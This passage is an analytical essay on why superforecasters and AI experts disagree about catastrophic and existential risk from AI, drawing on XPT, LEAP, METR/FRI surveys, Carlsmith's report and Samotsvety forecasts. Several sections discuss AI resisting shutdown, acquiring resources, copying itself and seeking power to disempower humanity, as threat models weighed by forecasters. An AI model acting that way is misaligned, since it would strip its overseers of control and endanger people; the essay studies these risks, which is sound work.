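A small pilot study separated the two parts. In August 2025, METR and FRI surveyed ten superforecasters and eight people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting about a scenario in which AI takes over much of AI research and so speeds up its own development. The measure was "effective compute", which counts both extra computing power and better methods. For example, using twice the computing power, with methods that need half as much of it for the same result, is a fourfold increase.

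Participants estimated the chance that some two-year period before 2029 would see as large an increase as the six years from 2018 to 2024, which would mean tripling the pace. The median was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters. Participants then gave a second estimate, assuming AI had been shown to beat human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The experts' median barely changed, rising to 20.5%, while the superforecasters' rose to 18%.

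The right kind of evidence about capability would thus have removed almost all of the disagreement by shifting the superforecasters' forecasts. Neither group would have learned much from AI beating people at day-long research tasks, though, because many already expected that by 2027.

The disagreement about what would follow was much more persistent. METR and FRI asked about four extreme events, including world energy consumption halving or doubling within a year and disasters on the scale of COVID-19. For every event, the experts' median estimate was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. When told to assume that the pace of AI progress had tripled or increased tenfold, both groups raised their estimates by similar proportions, so the gap remained as wide as before.

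The experts generally explained that they took a tripled pace to mean AGI had arrived, and they expected AGI to transform energy use. Superforecasters disagreed about whether it meant AGI, and they doubted that AGI would have such effects, citing technical and physical barriers and human intervention. The groups had eight and ten participants, and some forecasts differed by several orders of magnitude, so the medians could easily have come out differently. Still, a difference of more than 36-fold on four questions is unlikely to disappear in a larger sample drawn the same way.

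Evidence of the acceleration itself has since emerged. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities had been advancing since October 2025 at about twice their earlier rate (interval 1.3 to 3 times), and AI's own contribution probably accounted for most of the increase. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the reasoning. A doubled rate of progress at one company, measured on a capabilities index, also doesn't settle a question about a tripling of effective compute, but it does make the superforecasters' original 8% look low.

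### Large harms short of catastrophe

LEAP's ninth survey, from May and June 2026, asked whether AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median superforecaster gave this a 70% chance, compared with 62% for experts and 35% for the public. Superforecasters and experts both gave even odds that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

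People who reflexively bet on the status quo would not give such answers. Superforecasters in 2026 were quite willing to forecast serious and novel events caused by AI, and they were more willing than the experts to forecast the harm event. This doesn't show that their estimates for much larger events are reliable. A catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity would cause about 800 million deaths, 16 million times the lower threshold in the harm question. A forecaster could expect industrial accidents and cyberattacks because both have long histories, and still be too quick to dismiss something with no history.

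Superforecasters are also optimistic about AI's effects, so those who come to expect more powerful AI may raise their hopes as much as their fears. In LEAP's eighth survey, 70% of them expected AI to have a positive overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 58% of experts. The tenth survey covered such benefits, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* describes hopes that rapid progress could add ten years to life expectancy.

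Faster progress could nevertheless itself make AI more dangerous. In the ninth survey, the median expert put the chance that AI would cause the deaths of more than 10% of humanity by 2100 at 2% if progress up to 2030 was slow and 10% if it was rapid. Both optimists and pessimists argued that rapid progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. FRI's summary of the survey gives no superforecaster medians for this question. If superforecasters accept the experts' reasoning about speed, their repeated underestimates of AI progress would have made their estimates of catastrophic risk too low. If they think people would step in whatever the pace, as some argued in the pilot, those underestimates would have affected their risk estimates much less.

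## The reasons superforecasters gave for low extinction estimates

FRI had the XPT's participants explain their forecasts in writing, so the arguments for the low estimates are on record. A written reason may have led a forecaster to an estimate, or the forecaster may have found it afterwards to justify the estimate. One way to tell is to ask forecasters to assume the reason is wrong and see how much their estimates change.

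### What the XPT teams wrote

Hadshar and FRI took the arguments from each team's written summaries of its discussions. The teams usually didn't record who had made each argument, so some of the arguments for low estimates may have come from experts.

Several teams doubted that larger versions of existing models would lead to AGI and thought it would take at least one new breakthrough. Others noted that bold predictions of AGI had failed before. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took AI more seriously than most of the others, later wrote that many of them saw recent progress as "the same kind of hype that led to prior disappointments with AI". He couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. The doubt about larger models is a technical claim, and four years of rapid progress have weakened it. Distrusting a field because its earlier forecasts failed is closer to the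 status quo bias that critics describe, because it ignores what has changed.

Most teams argued that killing all but 5,000 people would be extremely hard. One pointed out that two million people live in the Sahara and that about ten thousand people belong to uncontacted tribes that need nothing from the rest of civilisation. Another thought an AI would have no more reason to hunt down remote villagers in Papua New Guinea than to exterminate raccoons.

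That is a good argument against extinction by an AI that hunts people down, but not against extinction by one that makes the planet uninhabitable as a side effect. Participants on the other side imagined an AI that removes oxygen from the atmosphere to stop metal corroding, or cools the Earth to suit its computers. The dispute is about what advanced AI could do and what its goals would be, and neither side has to assume that things will stay as they are.

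Survivors in remote places also can't explain much of the gap between the superforecasters and the experts. They would prevent extinction but not a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, so if they were the main reason for the low estimates, the two groups should have roughly agreed about the chance of catastrophe. But the experts' median estimate for catastrophe by 2100 was nearly six times the superforecasters', compared with eight times for extinction.

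Teams with low estimates expected people to fight back, regulate AI and keep it away from nuclear weapons. One participant saw no benefit in giving AI control of such weapons, because nuclear warfare involves delays that faster decisions wouldn't remove. Another team expected armed forces to give AI control anyway, because they want to respond more quickly to a suspected attack. The low estimates are hard to classify as status quo bias, because these teams expected humanity to survive, as a status quo forecast would, but only after large changes in laws and defences.

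One team's argument does look like status quo bias. The team judged it very unlikely that nearly everyone would die, even on the broadest reading of the base rate. But humanity's survival so far is weak evidence about the risk from a technology that didn't yet exist.

Superforecasters did not dismiss the danger. In surveys before and after the tournament, they gave AI the largest share of both a hypothetical extra $10,000 for reducing existential risks and 100 new researchers.

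### Assuming that AGI arrives

In the exit survey, FRI asked participants for the chance of human extinction if AGI had arisen by 2070. It defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or AI that changes the world as profoundly. It also asked about "transformative AI", meaning a year in which world output is more than 15% above its previous peak. The medians come from 78 superforecasters and 21 to 23 AI experts. (The first row differs from the XPT's headline figures because it covers only people who answered the exit survey.)

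| Assumption | Extinction by | Superforecasters | AI experts | Experts' figure as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (extinction from AI) | 2100 | 0.225% | 2% | 8.9 |
| AGI by 2070 | 2100 | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| AGI by 2070 | 2200 | 3% | 7% | 2.3 |
| Transformative AI by 2070 | 2100 | 1% | 3% | 3 |
| Transformative AI by 2070 | 2200 | 3% | 5% | 1.7 |

Superforecasters and experts disagree mostly about what AGI would do, not whether it will arrive. If AGI is assumed to arrive, the superforecasters' extinction estimate more than quadruples and the experts' triples, so the ratio of the experts' estimate to the superforecasters' falls only from about nine to six. That removes 18% of the gap on a logarithmic scale, where equal ratios count as equal distances. In percentage points, the gap widens from 1.8 to 5.

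Superforecasters tripled their estimate when the deadline for extinction moved from 2100 to 2200, while the experts hardly changed theirs. On a logarithmic scale, extending the deadline closed more than twice as much of the original gap between the two groups as assuming AGI's arrival did. Superforecasters evidently expected a long delay between AGI and any extinction, as the selection argument implies they would.

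When superforecasters and experts assumed transformative AI, the original gap between their estimates of extinction risk by 2100 shrank by about half, but only because the experts gave a lower figure than they did when assuming AGI. The experts may have thought that people would probably still control AI in an economy growing that fast.

These comparisons are rough because the exit survey did not repeat the XPT's definition of extinction, and its questions about AGI did not say that AI had to be the cause. The medians are also hard to reconcile. A forecaster's probability of extinction can't be lower than their probability of AGI by 2070 multiplied by their probability of extinction if it arrives. With the superforecasters' medians of 0.225% for extinction and 1% for extinction given AGI, the probability of AGI by 2070 could be at most 22.5%. But in the tournament, their median probability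 that Bostrom would have affirmed AGI was 20.5% by 2050 and 74.8% by 2100, which suggests about 42% by 2070. The mismatch may arise because the definitions differ and the median forecaster on one question is seldom the median forecaster on the next.

### Six steps to a catastrophe

Another group of superforecasters had to show exactly where they disagreed with Joe Carlsmith, a more worried researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy. His report splits the path to an existential catastrophe by 2070 into six steps and gives each a probability. It concerns AI systems that are highly capable, make plans, and understand what they could gain by having power over people. Open Philanthropy paid Good Judgment Inc. $231,000 for the superforecasters' reviews of the report.

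Twenty-one superforecasters, ten of whom Good Judgment classed as AI experts, worked alone in September 2022. They then challenged one another's views, other superforecasters joined them, and everyone could update their estimates in May 2023. Each step in the table is conditional on the earlier ones having happened.

| Step, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Superforecasters' median, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
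| Building such systems is possible and affordable | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 40% | 58% |
| Some seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% |
| That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
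| All six | 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters' medians for the first three steps multiply to 42%, twice Carlsmith's 21%, so they thought powerful AI that is hard to make safe was more likely than he did. Their medians for the last three steps multiply to 0.5%, compared with Carlsmith's 25%. A general expectation that little will change should have lowered their estimates for the first three steps too.

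The biggest difference is at the fifth step, after AI has done a trillion dollars of damage. A forecaster might give 5% because they expect governments to respond forcefully to a disaster on that scale, which is an argument about how governments behave. They might also give 5% because humanity has recovered from every disaster so far, but that reasoning is much closer to habit. The sixth step depends partly on values, since someone could think a world run by AI might turn out well.

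The reviewers also disagreed widely. Their first-round overall estimates ranged from practically zero to 15%, apart from one person who answered "20% or around 0%". The ten AI experts had a median of about 0.15%, no higher than that of the other superforecasters, so a lack of expertise doesn't explain the low numbers in this group. The whole group's median was 0.3%, and it had risen to 1% by May 2023, though some of the people in the group had changed by then.

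Multiplying medians can also be badly misleading here. The superforecasters' six final medians multiply to 0.2%, a fifth of their overall median. In the first round they multiplied to 0.9%, three times that round's overall median. The fiftyfold difference on the last three steps is therefore only a rough guide to where the disagreement lies.

Splitting a risk into steps may lower the estimate. In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, the forecaster Eli Lifland argues that the framing of Carlsmith's report could push both him and the reviewers toward numbers that are too low, because it focuses on avoiding a catastrophe when the task is to reach a state in which one is extremely unlikely. For example, if a catastrophe needs six things to go wrong, each with a 50% chance, its probability is 1.6%, whereas if safety needs six things to go right, each with a 90% chance,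 the probability that at least one fails is 47%.

Good Judgment's superforecasters also answered a more direct question. Assuming AGI by 2070, they gave a 6% chance that losing control of it would cause extinction or drastically limit humanity's future by 2200. They put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 40%. Multiplying the two gives 2.4%, more than twice their six-step estimate. The later deadline probably explains some of the difference, and the framing may explain some of the rest.

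### Eight weeks of argument

After the XPT, some readers suspected that superforecasters had never properly considered the case for AI risk. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes how FRI tested this in April and May 2023. FRI brought together 11 "skeptics", nine superforecasters and two XPT experts, and 11 "concerned" experts, found mainly through Open Philanthropy's staff and a wider search for AI safety researchers. It chose skeptics who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the XPT and had explained their reasons well. It expected the concerned participants to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. Because FRI chose the groups to disagree, the size of the gap between them is not evidence about superforecasters in general.

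This was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The skeptics read a series of essays arguing that advanced AI could transform the world this century, and most attended question sessions with AI risk specialists. Skeptics and concerned participants argued online and in about 35 moderated one-hour video calls, where each had to summarise the other's view. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

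The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. That meant extinction, or a collapse lasting at least a million years in which the population stayed below one million or world output stayed below $1 trillion a year. Over the eight weeks, the skeptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12% and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The arguments explained little of this small convergence. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them cited the response to AI that had begun among governments and the public. Five skeptics raised their estimates because of a change of view, and four lowered theirs. The skeptics' mean fell from 0.54% to 0.46%.

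By the end, each side could explain the other's best arguments much as the other side did. The skeptics therefore understood the case for concern and still kept their low estimates. However, FRI had picked these nine superforecasters for the quality of their reasoning, and McCluskey's complaint could still be true of many others in the XPT.

Rosenberg and colleagues also asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, which could happen even if people in remote places survived. The skeptics gave this 1% and the concerned group 32%. The skeptics' figure is about ten times their estimate of an existential catastrophe, so the difficulty of killing everyone clearly mattered to them, but it doesn't explain the remaining 32-fold gap between the groups.

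They also disagreed about what goals AI would have. The concerned group argued that an AI with almost any goal would benefit from acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown, which could bring it into conflict with people. Skeptics replied that only a small fraction of possible goals require everyone's death, that violence and deception have serious drawbacks, and that AI trained on human data would probably absorb human values. One skeptic put the chance that a sentient AI would seek human extinction at 15%, and thought some of the others would find that high. All of these claims can be argued on their merits, and someone who expected rapid change could believe any of them.

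### Powerful AI by 2100, dominant AI by 2450

The skeptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at cognitive work in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. They disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future. The concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the skeptics' was 2450, with three of the 11 skeptics answering "never". The skeptics therefore expected some 350 years to pass between AI overtaking people at nearly all cognitive work and AI displacing them as the main force.

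The skeptics gave several reasons to expect such a long delay. A few important tasks might still need people, as happened with self-driving cars. Robots might improve more slowly than software, and useful training data might run out. Powerful AI might also exist but not be widely used, because of its cost or a collective decision. The skeptics gave this last possibility a 20% chance by 2100, compared with the concerned group's 4%.

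Each of these reasons is plausible, and some have precedents. But they are all reasons to expect change to come later, and none obviously explains a delay of centuries. Of everything the skeptics said, this fits the selection argument best. The date is hard to interpret, though, because participants could disagree about whether AI advisers that faithfully served people would count as displacing them.

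The skeptics were not especially optimistic about the distant future. Participants estimated the chance of at least one severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in average life satisfaction below 4 out of 10.

| Period | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
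| No such harm by 3023 | 70% | 60% |

The skeptics gave a 30% chance of severe harm and the concerned group 40%. (The skeptics' figures add up to more than 100% because they are medians.) People who assumed the status quo would last would not have said 30%. But the skeptics put most of the danger after 2100, as the XPT's superforecasters did when they considered another century.

This partly overstates how much the groups agreed, because they had different harms in mind. The skeptics estimated a 4% chance that by 2100 people would misuse AI in a way that made life much worse, twice the concerned group's estimate. They put the chance of AI intentionally causing extinction by then at 0.02%, compared with the concerned group's 12%.

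### What would change their minds

Participants also looked for events before 2030 that would change their estimates. The most pairs of opponents would move closer together if METR or a similar organisation found that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The skeptics said this would raise their median estimate of existential catastrophe from about 0.1% to 1%. The concerned group's median would stay at 25%, so the ratio between the two medians would fall from 250 to 25.

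A tenfold increase after a single demonstration is a large response, and Rosenberg and colleagues found that skeptics were generally more willing to learn from demonstrations than from theory. But the skeptics gave such a demonstration only a 1% chance of occurring, compared with the concerned group's 25%. Averaged over both possible outcomes, learning whether it occurred would close only about 5% of the gap between a typical skeptic and concerned participant, mainly because the concerned participant would become less worried if it didn't.

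Expecting to change an estimate only slightly is not itself a sign of stubbornness. A forecaster's present estimate has to equal the average of their possible future ones, weighted by likelihood, so someone who gives a catastrophe a 0.1% chance can't be more than 10% confident of later giving it 1% or more.

The expectation of slow change can be tested in the same way. Skeptics gave a 2% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2070, while the concerned group gave 43%. The highest estimate among the skeptics was 11.2%, and the lowest in the concerned group was 15%. When asked to assume that such growth would happen, the skeptics gave an existential catastrophe a median chance of 0.5% and the concerned group 26%. That is a 52-fold gap, compared with 250-fold without that assumption, so assuming explosive growth removes a little over a quarter of the disagreement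 on a logarithmic scale. Across both groups, ten participants thought such growth would make a catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make one less likely, and four thought it would do neither.

This test may understate the effect of the habit of expecting little change. A forecaster who agrees to imagine an economic boom can still assume that everything after it will happen slowly, which could lower the estimate again at each later step. The exit survey's question about AGI may understate the effect for the same reason.

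Both groups gave the most weight to the views of people like themselves. The most informative event for the skeptics was the XPT's median superforecaster giving extinction from AI at least a 5% chance by 2030, which would raise the skeptics' own median to 1%. Seven of the nine skeptics who answered another question said they would not change their estimates if at least three of five well-known alignment researchers, who study how to make AI do what people intend, halved theirs. For the concerned group, those researchers' views mattered most. Rosenberg and colleagues think the most likely reason is that people expect peers they trust to change their minds only in response to important new information. That is sensible, but it could also preserve a shared bias, because each superforecaster would take the others' lack of alarm as evidence.

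### Two starting points

The Forecasting Research Institute concluded that the skeptics were "somewhat anchored on the assumption that the world usually changes slowly". This is the most direct support for the selection argument from Tetlock and his colleagues, because it describes how particular people reasoned. It doesn't show that they got the assumption from tournaments, or how much the assumption lowered their estimates.

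The concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often driven less intelligent ones extinct, as happened to large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. A forecaster who uses this comparison is taking the outside view just as much as one who counts past technologies that did not cause human extinction. To choose between the two comparisons, forecasters have to argue from what AI systems are like whether AI is more like a new technology or a new species. Accuracy on short-term political questions gives little guidance on that choice.

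The skeptics also doubted theoretical arguments with many steps, whether the conclusions were good news or bad. Both groups gave a 5% chance that by 2030 experts would agree on a theoretical solution to aligning AI. If that happened, the concerned group's estimate of an existential catastrophe would fall from 25% to 2%, while the skeptics' would not change. Although this even-handed distrust of theory is not a bias toward the status quo, it has a similar effect on someone who starts near zero, because most of the case for extinction from AI is still theoretical. FRI has not established whether people who distrust such arguments forecast more accurately than people who trust them.

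## Whether more accurate forecasters give lower risk estimates

If forecasters who are more accurate on short-term questions tend to give lower risk estimates, the XPT participants who did best on those questions should have given the lowest chances of catastrophe and extinction. FRI was able to check this in 2025.

### Accuracy on the resolved questions

Once 38 of the XPT's questions had answers, the Forecasting Research Institute sorted participants into four groups by their accuracy on those questions and compared the groups' median estimates of various risks by 2100. The estimates did not consistently rise or fall with accuracy. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

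This counts against the selection argument. A mechanical no-change forecast did at least as well on these questions as individual participants did, so people who habitually expect little change should have finished near the top. If they applied the same habit to extinction, they should have lowered the top group's estimates.

People who expected rapid change did better on the four questions about AI progress. If they also gave higher estimates of AI risk, their scores could have hidden a link between low risk estimates and accuracy on the other questions. The near-zero correlations for other dangers don't rule this out, because the Forecasting Research Institute found that participants who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for biological and nuclear risks. Testing several risks is therefore not much better than testing one.

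The result is an equal problem for anyone who trusts the 0.38% estimate because superforecasters have good records. That argument also depends on accurate forecasters giving lower estimates than inaccurate ones. Both sides could have cited a strong correlation, one as evidence of insight and the other as evidence of a habit of expecting the status quo to continue.

The test was weak, though, because even if FRI scored all 169 participants, chance alone could easily produce a correlation of up to 0.15 in either direction. Luck in the scores also makes any real correlation look smaller. The Good Judgment Project picked superforecasters based on at least 100 questions a season, and Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) note in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* that judging people on many questions reduces the importance of luck. If skill accounted for three-quarters of the variation in scores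 on 100 questions, it would account for about 53% on 38 similar questions, and a true correlation of −0.2 between skill and risk estimates would show up as about −0.15. Participants also received only a selection of the short-term questions, which makes their scores noisier.

A bigger problem is that superforecasters had already been selected for accuracy. If the standard deviation of people's extinction estimates were a factor of ten, and accuracy had a correlation of about −0.37 with the logarithm of the estimate, choosing the most accurate 2% of people would lower the typical estimate eightfold. That is the whole gap between the XPT's superforecasters and AI experts. But the chosen 2% would differ so little in accuracy that the correlation among them would be only about −0.13. With 88 superforecasters, chance alone often produces correlations of up to 0.2, so FRI could have found no correlation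 between accuracy and risk estimates among them even if selection explained the entire gap.

Unlike the superforecasters, the experts had not been selected for forecasting accuracy, so a link between accuracy and risk estimates should have been easier to see among them. The pooled result is therefore still some evidence. But the experts were also unusually accurate, far more so than FRI's sample of educated members of the public, which would make a link harder to see.

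Including the public doesn't reveal a clear pattern either. Answering in percentages, the public put the chance of human extinction from any cause at around 5%, while the XPT's median superforecaster said 1% by 2100 and its median expert said 6%. The experts were much more accurate than the public but about equally worried. (The public's answer depended so heavily on the wording that it is a poor basis for any comparison.)

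After the next questions resolve in 2030, FRI plans to check whether people who forecast well five to eight years ahead hold different views about extinction.

### Paying for forecasts of extinction

FRI also had a measure of skill that didn't depend on outcomes. It came from the way FRI paid participants for their long-range forecasts.

A tournament that rewarded accurate forecasts of whether humanity will be extinct by 2100 could pay out only if humanity survived. Even a forecaster who believed the chance of extinction was 20% would earn the most by saying zero. A tournament could pay out after a catastrophe that left survivors, but forecasters would still have to wait most of a lifetime for their money.

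In *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), Karger, Monrad and colleagues proposed paying forecasters for predicting one another's answers. The organisers recruit people with strong track records and divide them into two independent teams. Each person predicts the other team's median answer, and a smaller squared difference between the prediction and that median earns a larger prize. The organisers can pay as soon as both teams have answered. The XPT used this method for dates after 2030, with participants predicting both the superforecasters' and the experts' answers.

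The idea is that the best way to predict a careful forecaster is to do the same careful work. Karger and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie estimating how many people pandemics will kill over the next century. Each can say zero with no effort, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. They win a prize only if all three agree, and they could agree on any of these numbers. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the modelling, and expect anyone who does it to reach the same answer, they can win only by doing it too.

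The formal model behind this also shows how the method can fail. Let θ be the true answer, f a forecaster's answer and f̄ the average answer of the others. The forecaster cares about the truth and so loses α(f − θ)² by missing it, and loses π(f − f̄)² in prize money by differing from the others. The answer that minimises the expected loss is a weighted average:

f = (α × E[θ] + π × E[f̄]) / (α + π)

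Karger and colleagues assume that everyone's information is right on average. Each forecaster then expects the others' answers to match the truth, so the honest answer is also the most profitable. If everyone's information is instead too low by the same amount, b, the forecasters will agree just as closely and win just as much, but their median will be too low by b. Anyone who notices the error and expects the others to miss it should answer πb/(α + π) below what they believe, moving closer to the crowd as the prize grows.

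Karger and colleagues foresaw that people might shade their answers toward a bias they expect in others. They reply that this brings no benefit when the others have strong records, because superforecasters have been well calibrated on a broad range of questions. That is reasonable for elections and economic output, but for extinction from AI it assumes that superforecasters are well calibrated there too, which critics dispute. The XPT avoided part of the problem by asking for people's own beliefs separately, but forecasters who shared a bias could still score well.

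Forecasters might also ignore facts that they think only they know, put in little effort, or collude with friends on the other team. Large teams make it less likely that only one forecaster knows a fact. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding it, there is only a 0.5% chance that all of them miss it. To discourage low effort and collusion, Karger and colleagues suggest prizes for good explanations, anonymous teams and monitoring.

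### The participants who predicted others best

In both groups, participants who predicted other people well gave lower estimates of catastrophe and extinction. Hadshar and FRI compare the medians for AI among the top-scoring fifth of each group with those of the whole group:

| Group | Extinction by 2050 | Extinction by 2100 | Catastrophe by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All superforecasters (88) | 0.03% | 0.38% | 2.13% |
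| Top fifth of superforecasters (16) | 0.002% | 0.088% | 1.82% |
| All AI experts (29 or 30) | 1.1% | 3% | 12% |
| Top fifth of AI experts (5) | 0.08% | 0.24% | 3% |

The top superforecasters' estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was less than a quarter of the estimate for all superforecasters, and the top experts' estimate was about a twelfth of the estimate for all experts. The expert result tells us little because there were only five top experts, and one or two different people could have moved their median a long way. The top superforecasters gave nearly the same chance of catastrophe as the rest, so they differed mainly on the smallest probabilities.

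The scoring method may explain part of the pattern. People often assume that others think as they do. Someone who believes 0.01% and expects superforecasters to agree is wrong about their median by 0.37 percentage points. Someone who believes 5% and makes the same assumption is wrong by 4.62 points. If the XPT used the squared difference that Karger and colleagues proposed, the second person's penalty is about 156 times the first's. People with very low estimates would then score well without any special knowledge of other forecasters or AI.

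FRI and Hadshar warn that superforecasters scored higher than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters' forecasts. The two groups were about equally good at predicting experts' forecasts. Superforecasters are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another, so their advantage may reflect familiarity more than judgement.

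Familiarity could also matter within the group. If the superforecasters who know the community best also score highest, the 0.088% estimate may reflect what its most central members believe. A critic who thinks superforecasters absorb low expectations of change from one another would predict a low estimate from those members.

### Does predicting people go with predicting events?

The best evidence for reciprocal scoring comes from a randomised experiment in June 2021. Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 people recruited online to forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, including COVID-19 cases, oil prices and the weather. They offered one group $100 prizes for accuracy and a second group the same prizes for matching the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. A control group could win only by lottery.

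On the main measure, where lower is better, the median error was −0.53 for the group paid for accuracy, −0.52 for the group paid for matching superforecasters and −0.34 for the control group. On a second measure, which used each person's full range of predictions, the group paid for accuracy did slightly better than the group paid for matching superforecasters, scoring −0.61 compared with −0.51.

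The experiment shows that people work about as hard and perform about as well when they are rewarded for predicting what good forecasters will say. It doesn't show that the individuals who predict others best are also the most accurate, which we would need to know before preferring the 0.088% estimate to the 0.38% one. The questions also closed within a month and concerned quantities that superforecasters predicted better than the other groups did.

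Atanasov and Himmelstein address the point about individuals more directly. They divide the known signs of forecasting skill into five types and rank measures based on other people's forecasts second, behind measures based on actual outcomes. But they looked at simpler scores, such as how close a person's own forecast is to the crowd's, and left out methods like the XPT's, which ask people to predict others' answers separately. Closeness to the crowd is a sign of skill when the crowd is usually right, but people can also score well by sharing the crowd's mistakes.

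Before the XPT began, Tetlock and his co-authors called measures based on other people's judgements a "silver standard" and advised treating them "warily, as imperfect proxies" for accuracy. They said these measures were highly correlated with measures of accuracy, at least in the short run. FRI and Hadshar say that nobody has established whether the correlation holds for long-range forecasts.

The XPT's results give some reason to doubt that reciprocal scores are a close substitute for accuracy. Participants who were good at predicting others' forecasts gave lower risk estimates, but those who were good at predicting events did not. The second finding comes from a weak test, and both can be true even if the two skills are moderately related. Still, if reciprocal scores were a close substitute, the accurate participants should also have tended at least somewhat toward low estimates.

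### Samotsvety's much higher estimates

While the XPT was under way, another group of successful forecasters published far higher estimates. On 9 September 2022, Samotsvety (2022) gave a 25% chance that misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals that conflict with people's, would take over by 2100. The forecast assumed that no other catastrophe came before AI capable of this. The eleven members who took part gave answers from 3% to 91.5%. The group dropped the highest and lowest and took the geometric mean of the odds for the rest.

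Samotsvety has a strong forecasting record. It won the CSET-Foretell forecasting competition, and its website quotes the blogger Scott Alexander as saying it was about twice as good as the next-best team on relative Brier score. Eli Lifland, one of its founders, had the best all-time record on that platform as of February 2024, according to Samotsvety's *Team achievements*. His Brier score on Good Judgment Open was 0.23, compared with a median of 0.301. These results come from short-term questions much like those superforecasters answer, and a few of Samotsvety's members are superforecasters themselves.

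Samotsvety's 25% and the XPT superforecasters' 0.38%, a 66-fold difference, are answers to very different questions. Samotsvety's figure includes takeovers that leave everyone alive, which the XPT's does not. A fairer comparison is between forecasts that assume AGI arrives by 2070. On that assumption, Samotsvety gave a 38% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI, still about six times the 6% that Good Judgment's superforecasters gave for loss of control causing one by 2200.

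Both groups had also studied Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI. Samotsvety's members discussed it section by section over several weekly meetings. Lifland expected a lot of scepticism, but almost everyone seemed to give at least a 5% chance that such AI would disempower humanity by 2070, and many gave 10% or more. Good Judgment's reviewers ended at 1% for an existential catastrophe by the same date. They thought only 40% of cases of disempowerment would be existential catastrophes, so their figure implies very roughly a 2.5% chance of disempowerment. Two groups of proven forecasters who had worked through the same argument therefore differed by a factor of perhaps two to four, much less than if one compares their headline numbers directly.

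Samotsvety's membership probably explains some of the remaining gap. The founders invited people with strong records and sensible comments, mostly from Good Judgment Open, but added others through social connections. Lifland says this made the group lean more toward effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI is common. About five members had some AI expertise. Among the five forecasters who had not been highly engaged in effective altruism before joining, the estimated chance of a takeover was 14%, a little over half the whole group's estimate.

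Even 14% is well above the XPT superforecasters' median of 2.13% for a catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, although some superforecasters gave estimates much higher than the median. But these five Samotsvety members had spent weeks discussing the subject with more worried colleagues, so their answers weren't independent of the group's. A critic who suspects superforecasters of absorbing low expectations from their teammates should suspect the same kind of influence here, in the opposite direction.

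Lifland trusts Samotsvety's estimate more than a superforecaster average, while admitting to bias. One reason is effort. In the discussion under *Samotsvety’s AI risk forecasts*, a superforecaster strongly agreed that superforecasters sometimes don't try as hard as they could, because nobody rewards them for studying every question in depth. That complaint is fair for routine forecasts but doesn't fit the nine superforecasters in FRI's later study. They belonged to a group of skeptics who typically spent 80 hours on AI risk and barely changed their estimates. Another commenter objected that Lifland's examples of poor superforecaster predictions proved little, since anyone can find a few bad predictions by an elite group. Lifland agreed that a comparison on questions chosen in advance would be better and said a tournament between Samotsvety and superforecasters would be exciting.

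### Metaculus and individual forecasters

Forecasters on Metaculus, which anyone can join, gave probabilities of extinction between those of the XPT's two groups. FRI and Hadshar cite Metaculus forecasts of 1.9% for extinction from AI by 2100, which is five times the superforecasters' median, and 3.99% for an AI failure that kills more than a tenth of humanity, which is less than twice their median.

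The Metaculus forecasts have the incentive problem that reciprocal scoring was meant to solve, since forecasters lose no points for a low risk estimate if the world ends. That would push forecasts down, though a commenter who raised the problem thought the effect might be minimal. Lifland gives Metaculus little weight because the site rewards quick forecasts on many questions and because, by Lifland's guess, fewer than a fifth of its AI forecasters have done work equivalent to reading Carlsmith's report.

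In September 2022, Lifland estimated a 35% chance of a misaligned AI takeover by 2100, but said the estimate could end up anywhere between 10% and 90% after more thought. Alexander had singled out Samotsvety, Metaculus and possibly the forecaster Peter Wildeford for strong results in his prediction contests. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's XPT announcement noted that all three gave higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster, but conceded that this was a tiny sample, drawn from one community by someone who already shared its concern.

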